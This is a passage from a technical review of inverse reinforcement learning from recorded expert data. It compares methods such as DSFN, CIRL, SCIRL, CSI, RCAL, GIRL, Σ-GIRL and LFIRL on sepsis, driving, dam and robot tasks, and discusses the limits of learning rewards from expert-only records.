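Lee and colleagues answer that equal accuracy is a success because DSFN's task is harder. TRIL only copies decisions, whereas DSFN has to find a reward that leads to the same decisions when another algorithm optimises it. They accept that TRIL may be enough for anyone who only wants to imitate the expert in an unchanging environment, but they consider the reward useful for understanding what clinicians are trying to achieve and for acting when the environment changes.

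This is a reasonable defence of the comparison with TRIL. The demonstrations contain only the expert's choices, so there is no reason to expect the reward step to predict those choices better than a network trained directly on them. The reward step could also have made the predictions much worse, as it did for LSTD-μ. But the uses Lee and colleagues intend need a reward that reflects the clinicians' reasons, and agreement on doses is weak evidence of that. For example, a reward of 1 for giving no drug and 0 for any dose is a weighted sum of the features Lee and colleagues use. The best policy under this reward never gives a vasopressor. Because 85 per cent of the doses in the data are zero, that policy matches most of the clinicians' decisions without using any information about the patient.

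The learned reward does seem to use such information. Lee and colleagues plotted it against blood pressure, heart rate and platelet count, with one curve for a high dose and another for no drug. The high dose earned a higher reward when blood pressure and platelets were low and heart rate was high, as in septic shock. An intensive-care doctor confirmed that this pattern made sense. In the earlier version, they also say that the reward favours giving no drug once blood pressure or platelet count is stable.

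That switch is puzzling, because under the paper's description of the features, the difference in reward between two doses is the same for every patient, so two curves calculated for the same patients would never cross. Either the program used other features, or each curve averages over different patients, perhaps those who got the high dose and those who got nothing. In the second case, the curves would partly reflect which patients receive vasopressors, which a plot of the raw data could also show.

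None of the experiments changes the environment, so the claim that the reward transfers remains untested. Lee and colleagues say that many rewards explain the same demonstrations and that theirs is not guaranteed to be the clinicians' own. The sepsis study shows that a reward-learning loop can run on expert records alone without moving far from the clinicians' choices, but it gives little reason to believe that the reward explains those choices.

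### Predicting the effects of untried treatments

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, propose a variant with features that a doctor can interpret. They object that DSFN's rewards are weighted sums of hidden activations, which have no obvious medical meaning. They also object that DSFN uses only the patient's current state, although treatment usually depends on how a patient has changed over time.

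Their method, counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), uses the predicted outcomes of an action as its features:

φ(h, a) = E[Y[a] | h],

where h is the patient's history of measurements and treatments, and Y[a] is the set of measurements at the next step if the patient receives treatment a. For a cancer patient, the outcomes might be tumour volume and side effects. Both weights should then be negative, and a doctor who treats aggressively should have the larger weight on tumour volume. This reward can favour treatment for one patient and not another, because the predicted effect of a treatment depends on the history.

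Ordinary supervised learning can get these predictions wrong because doctors tend to treat patients who are getting worse. If those patients are also more likely to have severe side effects, the model's predictions may make the treatment look harmful. To remove the effect of the doctors' selection, Bica and colleagues train a recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, to represent patient histories in a way that doesn't reveal which treatment followed.

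The same model helps to estimate feature expectations. The target for a history h and an action a is

y = φ(h, a) + γ E[μ_θ(h′, a′)],

just as in DSFN, except that h′ is now the history the model predicts after action a. The action can therefore be any treatment, including one the patient never received. DSFN has no target for such an action. The model also predicts only one step ahead from a recorded history, which avoids some of the errors that build up when a learned simulator runs for a whole trajectory. The policy search uses the predicted histories too. CIRL then runs Abbeel and Ng's projection method from random starting weights, without a warm start.

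This doesn't remove the need for coverage. To estimate the effects of treatments reliably, Bica and colleagues assume that every treatment has a non-zero probability after every history, and that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and its outcome. The delivery driver who always turns left breaks the first assumption, so a model of the right turn would again be a guess. The second often fails in medicine, for example when a doctor reacts to a patient's appearance without recording it. A candidate policy may also lead to histories unlike any in the records, where estimates of later totals are unreliable even if next-step predictions are good.

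Bica and colleagues used a simulation to compare the learned weights with the true ones. At each step, a doctor decided whether to treat a tumour. Treatment shrank the tumour but increased the side effects, and both depended on the previous five steps. The learner got 10,000 trajectories from a doctor whose choices were partly random, as the method assumes. The true weights were −0.3 for tumour volume and −0.7 for side effects, and CIRL recovered them best over ten runs. A version with an ordinary model of patient histories also weighted side effects more heavily, but its weights varied much more between runs. A version that used only the current measurements failed.

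The table shows the average total reward of the learned policies at γ = 0.99 for three sets of true weights on volume and side effects. Numbers closer to zero are better. "DSFN with history" is Bica and colleagues' extension of DSFN to whole histories.

| Method | (−0.3, −0.7) | (−0.7, −0.3) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSFN | −3.56 | −4.32 | −3.77 |
| DSFN with history | −3.31 | −4.33 | −3.60 |
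| Ordinary model with history | −3.23 | −4.10 | −4.63 |
| CIRL | −2.89 | −3.92 | −3.41 |
| Expert | −2.72 | −3.61 | −2.81 |

CIRL also came closest to the expert for the same weights at γ = 0.5. The ordinary model with history used the same kind of features and the same loop, so CIRL's advantage over it probably comes from better predictions of the effects of untried treatments.

The simulation is more informative about rewards than the sepsis study because the true reward is known. It is also an easy case, because the doctor's reward was a weighted sum of the same two outcomes that the learner used as features. Once the scale is fixed and both weights are known to be negative, the only unknown is their ratio.

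Bica and colleagues then applied CIRL to 6,631 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III who had received antibiotics. CIRL matched the doctors' decisions 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for DSFN and 75.3 per cent for DSFN with history. The comparison leaves out plain imitation and a rule that always makes the most common decision, so it doesn't show whether the reward step improved on either.

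The largest reward weight was on temperature, followed by white blood cell count. This fits medical practice, since fever and a high white cell count are common signs of infection. But the projection method's weights reflect only where the expert still differs from the running mixture, so temperature was the feature on which the mixture's predictions still differed most from the doctors. This could be because doctors care most about fever, or because the earlier candidate policies controlled it poorly.

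## Recovering a reward without repeated policy optimisation

DSFN and CIRL still run Abbeel and Ng's loop, so in every round they have to find a good policy for a new reward, using data that records little besides the expert's own choices. On Klein's pendulum, this search needed more data than any other step. The loop uses it only to produce policies to compare with the expert's. Several methods avoid the search by comparing the expert's action with other actions in the same state, or the expert's policy with slightly altered versions of it.

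### Scoring actions by what the expert would accumulate

SCIRL (structured classification-based IRL) trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions and uses the classifier's parameters as the reward weights. Klein and colleagues' classifier picks the action a with the highest score w · μ_E(s, a), where μ_E(s, a) is the expert's successor features. This score is the action-value of a under the reward w · φ, so if the classifier predicts the expert's action correctly in every state, the expert's policy is optimal for that reward.

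The inputs are N recorded pairs of a state s_i and the expert's action a_i, and an estimate of μ_E(s, a). SCIRL then minimises

(1/N) Σ_i ( max_a [w · μ_E(s_i, a) + L(s_i, a)] − w · μ_E(s_i, a_i) ) + (λ/2) ‖w‖₂²,

where L is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. This is the hinge loss from maximum margin planning, but the maximum covers a handful of actions instead of every path on a map, so SCIRL needs no planner.

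The driver who keeps right on the two-lane road has feature expectations of (10, 0) for staying in the right lane and (9.1, 0.9) for leaving it once. The difference, (0.9, −0.9), is the same for a car that starts in the left lane. The shortest weight vector that puts the expert's action ahead by 1 has weights of 0.56 for the right lane and −0.56 for the left.

Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward R if the classifier is accurate. Let V* be the value of the best policy under R and V_E the value of the expert's policy. Averaged over the states the expert visits,

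E[V*(s) − V_E(s)] ≤ C/(1 − γ) · ( e_μ + 2γ e_c ‖R‖_∞/(1 − γ) ).

Here e_c is the share of states in which the classifier picks the wrong action, ‖R‖_∞ is the largest absolute reward, and e_μ measures how much the errors in w · μ_E(s, a) differ between actions. C is at least 1 and grows when some other policy would visit certain states much more often than the expert does.

The bound is often loose. Suppose the feature expectations are exact, C is 1, rewards are at most 1, and the classifier is wrong in 1 per cent of states. The bound is then 1.8 at γ = 0.9, where the highest possible value is 10, but 198 at γ = 0.99, where the highest possible value is 100. C is infinite if another policy can reach a state that the expert never visits, as with the driver who never enters the left lane.

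A reward of zero would also make the expert optimal. Klein and colleagues reply that zero weights give every action the same score, so the classifier would have to guess and its error would be the worst possible. This is a good reason to expect a non-trivial reward, though not necessarily the expert's own.

### The heuristic for untried actions

When only expert transitions exist, the learner can estimate μ_E(s, a) for the action the expert took by adding up the discounted features along the rest of the recording. There are no data for the other actions. Klein and colleagues assume that any other action merely delays the expert's action by one step, during which no features accumulate:

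μ_E(s, a) = γ μ_E(s, a_E) for every action a other than the expert's action a_E.

They call this assumption optimistic, and their guarantee doesn't cover it. The assumption also makes the expert's lead over every other action equal to (1 − γ) w · μ_E(s, a_E), so the classifier only has to make the expert's own value large. A constant reward of 1 gives exactly the required lead of 1 in every state. The penalty on large weights instead favours rewarding the features that the expert accumulates most. If no feature is negative, no weight is negative either, and a feature that the expert never triggers, such as a collision, gets a weight of zero.

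This probably did little harm in their highway test. They divided the states into 729 cells by the car's speed and the positions of the car and its nearest neighbour, and used the cells as features. A learner rewarded only in the expert's usual cells has a reason to avoid the cells where cars collide, but it might not have one if the features were few and broad.

The expert in this test optimised a hand-written reward that favoured speed, penalised leaving the road, and penalised collisions more heavily. It supplied between 9 and 400 transitions, and Klein and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times. With about 100 transitions, the optimal policy for SCIRL's reward did as well as Abbeel and Ng's projection method, which had an exact model of the simulator and ran for 70 rounds. Both performed nearly as well as the expert. A plain classifier did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL did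 with about ten. SCIRL also ran roughly 100 times faster than the projection method.

The comparison with the plain classifier isn't quite fair, though. SCIRL learned its reward from expert transitions alone, but finding the optimal policy for that reward requires information about the effects of other actions, which the classifier didn't have.

### Reading the reward from a classifier's scores

CSI, or cascaded supervised IRL, doesn't need feature expectations. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, start with any classifier that gives each action a score q(s, a). They treat these scores as optimal action-values and work out which reward would produce them. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* describes this as applying the Bellman equation in reverse:

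R(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ E[max_a′ q(s′, a′)].

For each recorded transition, CSI calculates the right-hand side using the observed next state. A regression then averages out the effects of chance and extends the reward to other states and actions.

Suppose a classifier for the two-lane road gives a score of 1 to choosing the right lane and 0 to choosing the left, whichever lane the car is in. At γ = 0.9, the reward is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for choosing the right lane and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for choosing the left. Always choosing the right lane is optimal under this reward, which matches the classifier's preference.

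Adding 5 to both scores for a car in the left lane leaves the classifier's choices unchanged, but the reward for moving from right to left falls to −5.4 and the reward for coming back rises to 5.1. This is potential shaping again, with the added amount equal to −Φ. Training a classifier determines only how the scores within a state compare, so CSI's reward depends partly on the arbitrary level of those scores. The expert is optimal at any level, but the reward may not transfer.

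Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is near-optimal under CSI's reward. In tests on mountain car and the highway simulator, CSI compared well with other methods when it had only expert transitions, though it too needed heuristics to work without other data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses similar steps for softmax IRL, which assumes that the expert takes better actions more often. A classifier estimates the probability of each action, and a series of regressions solves a linear equation that the maximum-likelihood solution satisfies.

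### Penalising the implied reward

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, use the reversed Bellman equation while the classifier is still training. Their method, RCAL, minimises the usual hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the reward that the scores imply:

λ · (1/M) Σ_j |q(s_j, a_j) − γ max_a q(s′_j, a)|.

The sum runs over M recorded transitions, some of which can come from someone other than the expert. The penalty is small when most implied rewards are close to zero, as they are if the expert's true reward is sparse (zero in most states).

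The penalty passes information from the expert's states to states the expert never visited. Suppose staying in the right lane scores 1, and another driver's recordings show a car moving from the left lane to the right and a car staying in the left lane. The penalty is zero for the first transition if moving right scores 0.9, and for the second if staying left scores 0.81. With these scores, a learner in the left lane moves back to the right, although the expert never demonstrated that move.

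RCAL outputs a policy directly by taking the action with the highest score, so there is no need to optimise the implied reward afterwards. It also needs no hand-chosen features, because it uses boosting to build q as a sum of small decision trees. But the penalty makes the objective non-convex, so training may stop at a suboptimal solution.

Piot and colleagues used the same highway simulator again, but this time LSPI had to turn SCIRL's reward into a policy using only the available recordings. With expert data alone, LSPI didn't converge and SCIRL failed. RCAL did better than SCIRL and somewhat better than the same classifier without the penalty. When Piot and colleagues added 100 random trajectories of ten steps each, SCIRL and RCAL performed about equally well, and much better than the plain classifier. RCAL used 30 trees, and SCIRL used 3,645 features.

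They also generated 100 random MDPs, known as Garnets, with up to 10 actions and up to 100,000 states. Each action could lead to any of several neighbouring states, much like the effect of noise in a real machine. One state in ten had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. RCAL performed best with expert data alone, though only slightly better than the plain classifier, and was clearly the best when random trajectories were added. These problems suit RCAL because its penalty assumes that rewards are sparse.

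The highway results also show why SCIRL and CSI save less work than they seem to. Both methods avoid solving a reinforcement learning problem in every round, but anyone who wants a policy still has to solve one at the end, and expert recordings alone may not be enough to do that.

### Where the gradient vanishes

Another family of methods compares the expert with small changes to the expert's own policy. Suppose the policy has d adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and write μ(θ) for its feature expectations. Its value under reward weights w is w · μ(θ). If the expert's parameters θ_E maximise this value, no small change to them can increase it, so the gradient is zero:

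G w = 0, where G has the entries G_uv = ∂μ_v/∂θ_u at θ_E.

G is the Jacobian of the feature expectations, a table with one row for each policy parameter and one column for each feature. The expert's reward weights must be in G's null space, the set of vectors it maps to zero.

For example, suppose a driver chooses a speed v for each trip, in tens of metres per second, that varies randomly around an average of θ = 2. The features are v for progress and −v² for danger. Raising the average speed slightly increases the first feature at a rate of 1 and decreases the second at a rate of 2θ = 4, so G = (1, −4). The gradient is zero only if progress weighs four times as much as danger. If the weights add up to 1, they are 0.8 and 0.2, and the reward 0.8v − 0.2v² is highest at v = 2.

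The learner can estimate G without a simulator. By the policy gradient theorem,

∂μ_v/∂θ_u = E[ Σ_t γ^t φ_v(s_t, a_t) Σ_{l ≤ t} ∂ log π_θ(a_l | s_l)/∂θ_u ],

where the average runs over the expert's own trajectories. The inner sum is positive when the actions so far are ones that a higher θ_u would make more likely. The formula therefore uses the expert's random variations as small experiments, and checks whether more of feature v follows when the expert happens to drive a little faster than usual. It requires the probabilities of the expert's actions, which the learner gets by behavioural cloning.

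Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, turned this idea into an algorithm called GIRL. An estimate of G contains noise, and usually no weights make the estimated gradient exactly zero. GIRL therefore looks for the weights that make it smallest:

minimise ‖Ĝ w‖ subject to w ≥ 0 and Σ_v w_v = 1.

This problem is convex and quick to solve. The constraints exclude the zero vector, but they require the designer to know whether each feature is good or bad, as in Syed and Schapire's game.

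GIRL fails when the recordings contain too little variation. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the recordings don't show what other actions would lead to. A zero gradient also doesn't prove that a policy is optimal, since the gradient is zero at the worst policy too. A feature that the expert's choices never affect has a column of zeros in G, so putting all the weight on it makes the gradient vanish. If the expert never comes near a collision, GIRL may put all the weight on the collision feature, whereas SCIRL's heuristic gives it none.

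Several weight vectors may make the gradient zero. *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, uses second derivatives to choose among these rewards the one that most penalises deviations from the expert's policy. This criterion serves the same purpose as the margin in max-margin methods.

### Allowing for noise in the gradient

GIRL treats every entry of Ĝ as equally reliable. Suppose one candidate reward leaves a gradient of 0.3 in a direction where the standard error is also 0.3, and another leaves 0.1 where the standard error is 0.02. GIRL selects the second because its gradient is smaller. But the first gradient is only one standard error from zero and could easily be noise, while the second is five standard errors from zero.

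Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, take this into account. Their method, Σ-GIRL, assumes that Ĝ is a true Jacobian M plus Gaussian noise with covariance Σ/n, where n is the number of trajectories. This is reasonable for large n because Ĝ is an average over trajectories. Σ-GIRL then searches for the weights w and the Jacobian M that make the estimate most likely, under the condition that M w = 0. The best M for any given w has a closed form, which leaves

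minimise (Ĝ w)ᵀ Σ_w⁻¹ (Ĝ w) subject to w ≥ 0 and Σ_v w_v = 1.

Σ_w is the covariance of the noise in Ĝ w, apart from the factor 1/n, so Σ-GIRL minimises the gradient relative to its uncertainty. The problem is no longer convex in general, although one choice of Σ reduces it to GIRL.

Ramponi and colleagues prove that the expected error in the weights satisfies

E‖ŵ − w_E‖₂ ≤ √( 16 d k ‖Σ‖₂ / (s² n) ),

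where ŵ is the estimate, w_E is the expert's true weight vector, and s is the smallest non-zero singular value of the true Jacobian. Four times as many trajectories halve the bound. A small s means that some other weight vector almost makes the gradient vanish, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Unlike SCIRL's guarantee, this one concerns the reward itself.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The expert must be optimal for a weighted sum of the chosen features, with no negative weights, and no other such weight vector may make the gradient zero. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy. The theorem also assumes an unbiased estimate of the Jacobian and the true Σ, but in practice the learner has a cloned policy and estimates Σ from the data. The bound doesn't include cloning errors.

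The bound is also large for realistic problems. In the gridworld below, the policy has 162 parameters and the reward has three features. With 30 trajectories, the bound is about 16 times √‖Σ‖₂/s. Two allowed weight vectors can't be more than 1.41 apart, so the bound is informative only if √‖Σ‖₂ is below about 9 per cent of s.

In one experiment, an agent moved continuously through a square, with reward features for reaching a goal, avoiding the border and keeping movements small. With about 30 trajectories, Σ-GIRL recovered the expert's weights almost exactly, and a policy trained on them performed correspondingly well. GIRL also did fairly well, but relative entropy IRL did much worse. CSI didn't find suitable weights, perhaps partly because the level of a classifier's scores is arbitrary.

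Σ-GIRL also beat GIRL and relative entropy IRL on a two-dimensional control problem with four equal weights. Ramponi and colleagues made the expert's actions much noisier in one dimension than in the other to show the benefit of modelling the noise. Both experiments are good evidence that reward weights can be recovered from expert recordings when the assumptions hold, but they used only three or four features, and the experts were simulated policies from the family the method assumes. In the gridworld, 99 per cent of the true weight was on a single feature.

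### Grouping experts by goal

Recordings often come from several people with different aims. Σ-GIRL can sort them because it gives a likelihood p(D_i | w), which measures how well the weights w explain the recordings D_i of expert i. Ramponi and colleagues fix the number of goals in advance and alternate between two steps:

1. For each expert i and goal j, compute the probability that i pursues j, which is proportional to α_j p(D_i | w_j), where α_j is the share of experts estimated to have that goal.
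2. Re-estimate the shares and each goal's weights, counting each expert in proportion to these probabilities.

This is expectation-maximisation, a standard clustering method. It is iterative, but each round solves only a few small problems for w, without finding a new policy.

One test of Σ-GIRL used a grid with puddles, where some agents walked straight through the puddles and others went around them, above or below. Σ-GIRL put all the agents that avoided puddles in one group, although their paths differed. This grouping improved the recovered rewards, because demonstrations from the agent that always went above were not enough to recover the right weights until those from the agent that went below were added. Maximum-likelihood IRL grouped the agents less accurately. It took 61 seconds with five demonstrations per agent and 93 seconds with 100, while Σ-GIRL took 1.25 and 1.5 seconds.

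Ramponi and colleagues then applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts. Together these accounts followed 5,745 others, which posted 468,304 tweets between November 2018 and January 2019. The owners of the 14 accounts could choose whether to retweet each tweet they saw. The features were the popularity of the tweets they retweeted, the number of retweets among the last ten tweets they saw, and a measure of the time between retweets.

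| Group | Popularity | Recent retweets | Time between retweets | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 4 |

Group 3 contained a bot, a company and two human resources managers, who might well care about popularity. The other weights are harder to interpret. Ramponi and colleagues conclude that group 1 likes to retweet often and that group 2 doesn't, but the main evidence for both is a positive weight on the time between retweets. That feature grows with the gap, so a positive weight should favour waiting in both groups. The data are also partly guesswork. Nobody knew which tweets the users had seen, so Ramponi and colleagues assumed a 1 per cent chance that a user had seen any given tweet.

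In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) object that methods of this kind need hand-made features and the right number of groups. Their method first clusters the trajectories by similarity of behaviour and then learns a separate reward for each cluster, without fixing the number of clusters. The disadvantage is that it may put people who pursue the same goal in different ways into different clusters, like the two agents who went around the puddles on opposite sides.

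### Ten drivers and a dam

Some of the researchers who developed Σ-GIRL later tried it on human decisions. Ten people drove on a simulated three-lane highway for 5.5 hours in total, deciding when to change lanes while the program controlled their speed. The three penalties were for failing to use a free lane on the right, changing lanes, and being close to the car in front. The last penalty also reflected a desire for speed, since the program slowed down behind other cars.

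With four groups, Σ-GIRL put three drivers who kept right and overtook slow cars in one group, five who cared mainly about speed in another, and each of the remaining two in a separate group. Clustering the drivers by their feature expectations gave less sensible groups, mixing the three who kept right with two of the fast drivers and separating another fast driver from the rest. Feature expectations depend on how somebody drives as well as why, so drivers with the same aim can have quite different feature expectations. Similarly, a policy cloned from one driver often predicted the choices of others in the same group poorly.

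Nobody knew these drivers' true rewards, but the simulator allowed an indirect check. Policies trained on each group's recovered reward generally scored highest under that reward, followed closely by the group's own drivers, while the other drivers scored much lower. In one group, the trained policy scored lowest, apparently because the policy search failed.

The other case had no simulator. The operator of the dam on Lake Como, in northern Italy, has to keep the lake low enough to prevent floods but full enough to irrigate farms in summer. The records cover daily decisions from 1946 to 2010. When Σ-GIRL fits one set of weights to all 65 years, it gives 0.47 to preventing floods, 0.34 to meeting the demand for water and 0.19 to avoiding drought.

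An extension of the method divides the record into periods with different weights. With five periods, the weights in the first two, up to 1959, mostly favour flood control. From 1960 to 1988, water demand has the largest weight, 0.47, and flood control has 0.33. The weight on flood control is 0.94 from 1989 to 2002, after the lake reached its highest recorded level in 1987. From 2003 to 2010, a time of severe droughts, the weights are 0.59 for drought, 0.41 for water demand and zero for flood control.

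This history is plausible, and no other method in this family has been tried on a longer record of one person's work. But people who already knew about the floods and droughts chose the number of periods partly by judgment, and the change in 1989 came more than a year after the flood that supposedly caused it. A weight of 0.94 could also mean that the operator's releases barely affected the flood penalty in those years, since a feature that the expert can't influence adds nothing to the gradient. It also seems unlikely that the operator stopped caring about floods altogether in 2003.

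### Q-score matching

Chen and colleagues apply the idea of reading a reward from action-values to robots with continuous actions, such as the angle of a joint. Their loop-free method, LFIRL, assumes that the expert chooses better actions more often:

π_E(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/κ ).

Here π_ref is a reference policy that describes behaviour without any goal, for example choosing actions uniformly at random. Q is the expert's action-value, V(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and κ sets how random the expert is. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the action removes V:

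∇_a log π_E(a | s) = ∇_a log π_ref(a | s) + (1/κ) ∇_a Q(s, a).

The left-hand side is called the score, and it points towards actions that the expert takes more often. With a uniform reference policy, Q rises in the same direction. Suppose an expert's steering angles in some state are normally distributed with mean 10 degrees and standard deviation 2 degrees. The score is then −(a − 10)/4, so Q must be −κ(a − 10)²/8 plus an unknown constant for that state.

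LFIRL gets the score from a diffusion policy, a network that learns to turn random noise into expert-like actions through many small corrections. It then works in three stages:

1. Train a network for Q whose slope matches the score, and which also puts each expert action ahead of slightly altered actions by a margin. Estimate V from Q.
2. Find the unknown constant b(s) for each state. LFIRL chooses constants that keep the implied rewards small and make Q zero once a task has ended.
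3. Fit a reward network to Q(s, a) − γ V(s′), using the corrected values.

The constant b(s) is the same ambiguity that affects CSI, and the correction for it resembles RCAL's penalty. Chen and colleagues got worse results in their tests when they left the correction out.

They compared LFIRL with eight other methods on three mazes, a robot kitchen, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, and a robot hand that turns a pen. The table shows the training time, including that of the diffusion policy, and the Pearson correlation between the recovered and true rewards. The fastest of the other methods is often not the most accurate.

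| Task | Hours, LFIRL | Hours, fastest rival | Correlation, LFIRL | Correlation, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| T-shaped block | 0.62 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

LFIRL was the fastest method on every task and had the highest correlation on five of the six. Chen and colleagues attribute its speed to avoiding repeated policy optimisation rather than to working offline, since offline methods that repeatedly optimise a policy were still slow.

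A high correlation doesn't guarantee a useful reward. Policies trained on LFIRL's rewards solved the small maze 98 per cent of the time but the large one only 31 per cent, although the correlation was about the same in both. A few wrong rewards at important points can ruin a route while hardly affecting the correlation. A useful reward can also correlate poorly, because potential shaping can lower the correlation without changing the best policy.

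The success rate depends heavily on the margin used in stage 1. In the small maze, halving the margin reduced the rate from 98 to 57 per cent, and doubling it reduced the rate to 61 per cent. With a simulator, one can try several margins and keep the best, but a hospital that has only records can't.

LFIRL also needs more than expert transitions, because it estimates V and fits the reward partly on data collected under the reference policy. It is therefore offline but not truly batch. The choice of reference policy also affects the result. A uniform policy worked better on two simulated walking and swimming tasks, and a Gaussian one on a hopping task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations alone can't generally separate an unknown reference policy from the reward. If a driver often steers slightly to the left, the recordings don't show whether the driver prefers the left or steers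 that way out of habit.

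## What recorded expert data can and cannot support

Anyone with recordings of an expert can clone the expert's actions without learning a reward. On the sepsis data, cloning predicted the doctors' choices as well as DSFN did, and it is a much simpler method. Learning a reward can work better than cloning, but mainly when the learner knows, or can find out, what happens after actions the expert didn't take.

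### What a cloned policy can lose

Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, bound the loss of a cloned policy without assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Scale the rewards so that each of the task's T steps earns between 0 and 1. The learner trains one classifier per step, and each classifier disagrees with the expert with probability at most ε in the states the expert reaches. The cloned policy then scores at most

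2√ε T²

below the expert.

The T² is easiest to see when the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once during a run is at most εT, and a run with a disagreement loses at most T, so the average loss is at most εT².

The square root appears because experts may vary their actions, so a classifier that always picks one action in a given state must sometimes be wrong. Syed and Schapire divide the states into those where the expert takes the classifier's action with probability at least 1 − ε₁ and the rest, which make up at most a fraction ε/ε₁ of the expert's visits. The first group adds at most ε₁T² to the loss and the second at most (ε/ε₁)T². The sum of these bounds is smallest when ε₁ = √ε, which gives 2√ε T².

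The second bound is 4εT³ + Δ, where Δ is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible policy. Good experts are easier to imitate because their inconsistencies are harmless. If an optimal expert chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, both must be optimal, so a learner that always takes the first loses no reward even though it disagrees with the expert half the time.

Both bounds are loose. No policy can lose more than T, and the bounds fall below T only when ε is under 1/(4T²), which is 0.06 per cent for a 20-step hospital stay. Even the εT² bound for a consistent expert falls below T only when the error is under 5 per cent, and the cloned sepsis policy disagreed with the doctors 20 per cent of the time. The bounds therefore can't show that this policy is good, though it may be.

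### Why errors compound without a simulator

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, show that some tasks do produce losses proportional to T². In one of their examples, the expert never falls off a cliff, but a single wrong action sends the learner over the edge, where it incurs a penalty of 1 at every remaining step.

Suppose a run has 100 steps, and the learner goes over the edge of a cliff on the first step 10 per cent of the time but otherwise acts perfectly. It loses about 10 points per run on average. If it can compare its actions with the expert's only in the recorded states, it finds an average of 0.1 disagreements per run, or 0.1 per cent of the steps. The recordings contain no states at the bottom of the cliff, so each fall counts as one mistake.

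Rollouts would show that the learner spends about 10 per cent of its time at the bottom. To reduce the measured error to 0.1 per cent, the learner would have to fall in only one run in a thousand, and its loss would be about 0.1 points. Without a simulator, the loss can be 100 times as large for the same measured error.

Swamy and colleagues prove worst-case rates for three kinds of comparison. ε is the error that remains after training, and h is the most total reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

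| What the learner compares | What it needs | Loss, up to a constant | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature or reward totals over whole runs | A simulator or the real environment | εT | Abbeel and Ng's loop |
| Actions in the expert's states | Recordings only | εT² | Behavioural cloning |
| Actions in the learner's own states | The environment and an expert to ask | εhT | DAGGER |

On an ordinary road where the expert can steer back within a few steps, h is small, so asking the expert prevents most of the compounding of errors. On the cliff, h is about T, so the third rate is no better than the second.

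A small ε may also be much harder to reach when the learner has to search over whole runs. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a 20-step task with five actions has about 95 trillion possible runs. A learner that matches the expert's action one step at a time makes just 20 choices among five actions. Swamy and colleagues describe the extra search as the easily overlooked drawback of the better rate.

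The worst case isn't always typical. In tests on two simulated robot tasks, cloning matched the expert on both once it had enough demonstrations. On one, which used a running robot called HalfCheetah, a method that used rollouts did well with far fewer demonstrations.

An IRL method with only expert recordings can't observe its own falls either, so learning a reward doesn't by itself give the learner the better rate.

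Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked whether it is worth estimating a reward. They compared apprenticeship learning reduced to classification with IRL followed by optimisation of the learned reward, and described their answers as partial. In their later highway experiment, SCIRL's reward beat a plain classifier only after they added random trajectories to the data.

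### Rewards that remain possible

More data about the expert's actions can't settle what the other actions would have done. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, work out what this means for the reward. They call a reward feasible if the expert's policy earns the highest possible total under it. When some transitions are missing from the data, they define two sets that the learner can still identify:

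- the sub-feasible set contains rewards that make the expert optimal however the missing transitions turn out;
- the super-feasible set contains rewards that make the expert optimal for at least one way of filling them in.

The true feasible set lies between them. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter limits are learnable from the data.

Suppose the driver of the delivery van that always turns left onto the main road dislikes crossing oncoming traffic. The reward is −0.5 for turning left, 1 for a step on the main road, and 0 for everything else. Turning left is optimal if the right turn leads to a dead end, but turning right is better if it also leads to the main road. This reward function is therefore in the super-feasible set but not the sub-feasible one, and more recordings of left turns won't change that because they don't show where the right turn leads.

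The same reasoning applies to every state the expert visits. An untried action might lead to exactly the same next states as the expert's action, in which case only the immediate rewards differ. A reward in the sub-feasible set must therefore satisfy

R(s, a_E) ≥ R(s, a)

for the expert's action a_E and every other action a. Such a reward can never describe an expert who accepts an immediate cost for a later benefit, such as a doctor who prescribes a drug with unpleasant side effects.

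A reward that depends only on the state satisfies this inequality automatically, but the problem remains. If a driver goes through a slow tunnel to get home, the recordings alone can't establish that a reward for being home explains that choice, because an untried turn before the tunnel might lead straight home.

The sub-feasible set always includes a reward of 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other, which only restates the recorded actions. Lazzati and colleagues call this result a bitter lesson because it brings IRL with expert-only data close to behavioural cloning. Exploratory data help by showing the learner where the right turn leads. If it leads somewhere different from the left turn, the sub-feasible set includes rewards that are higher for turning right.

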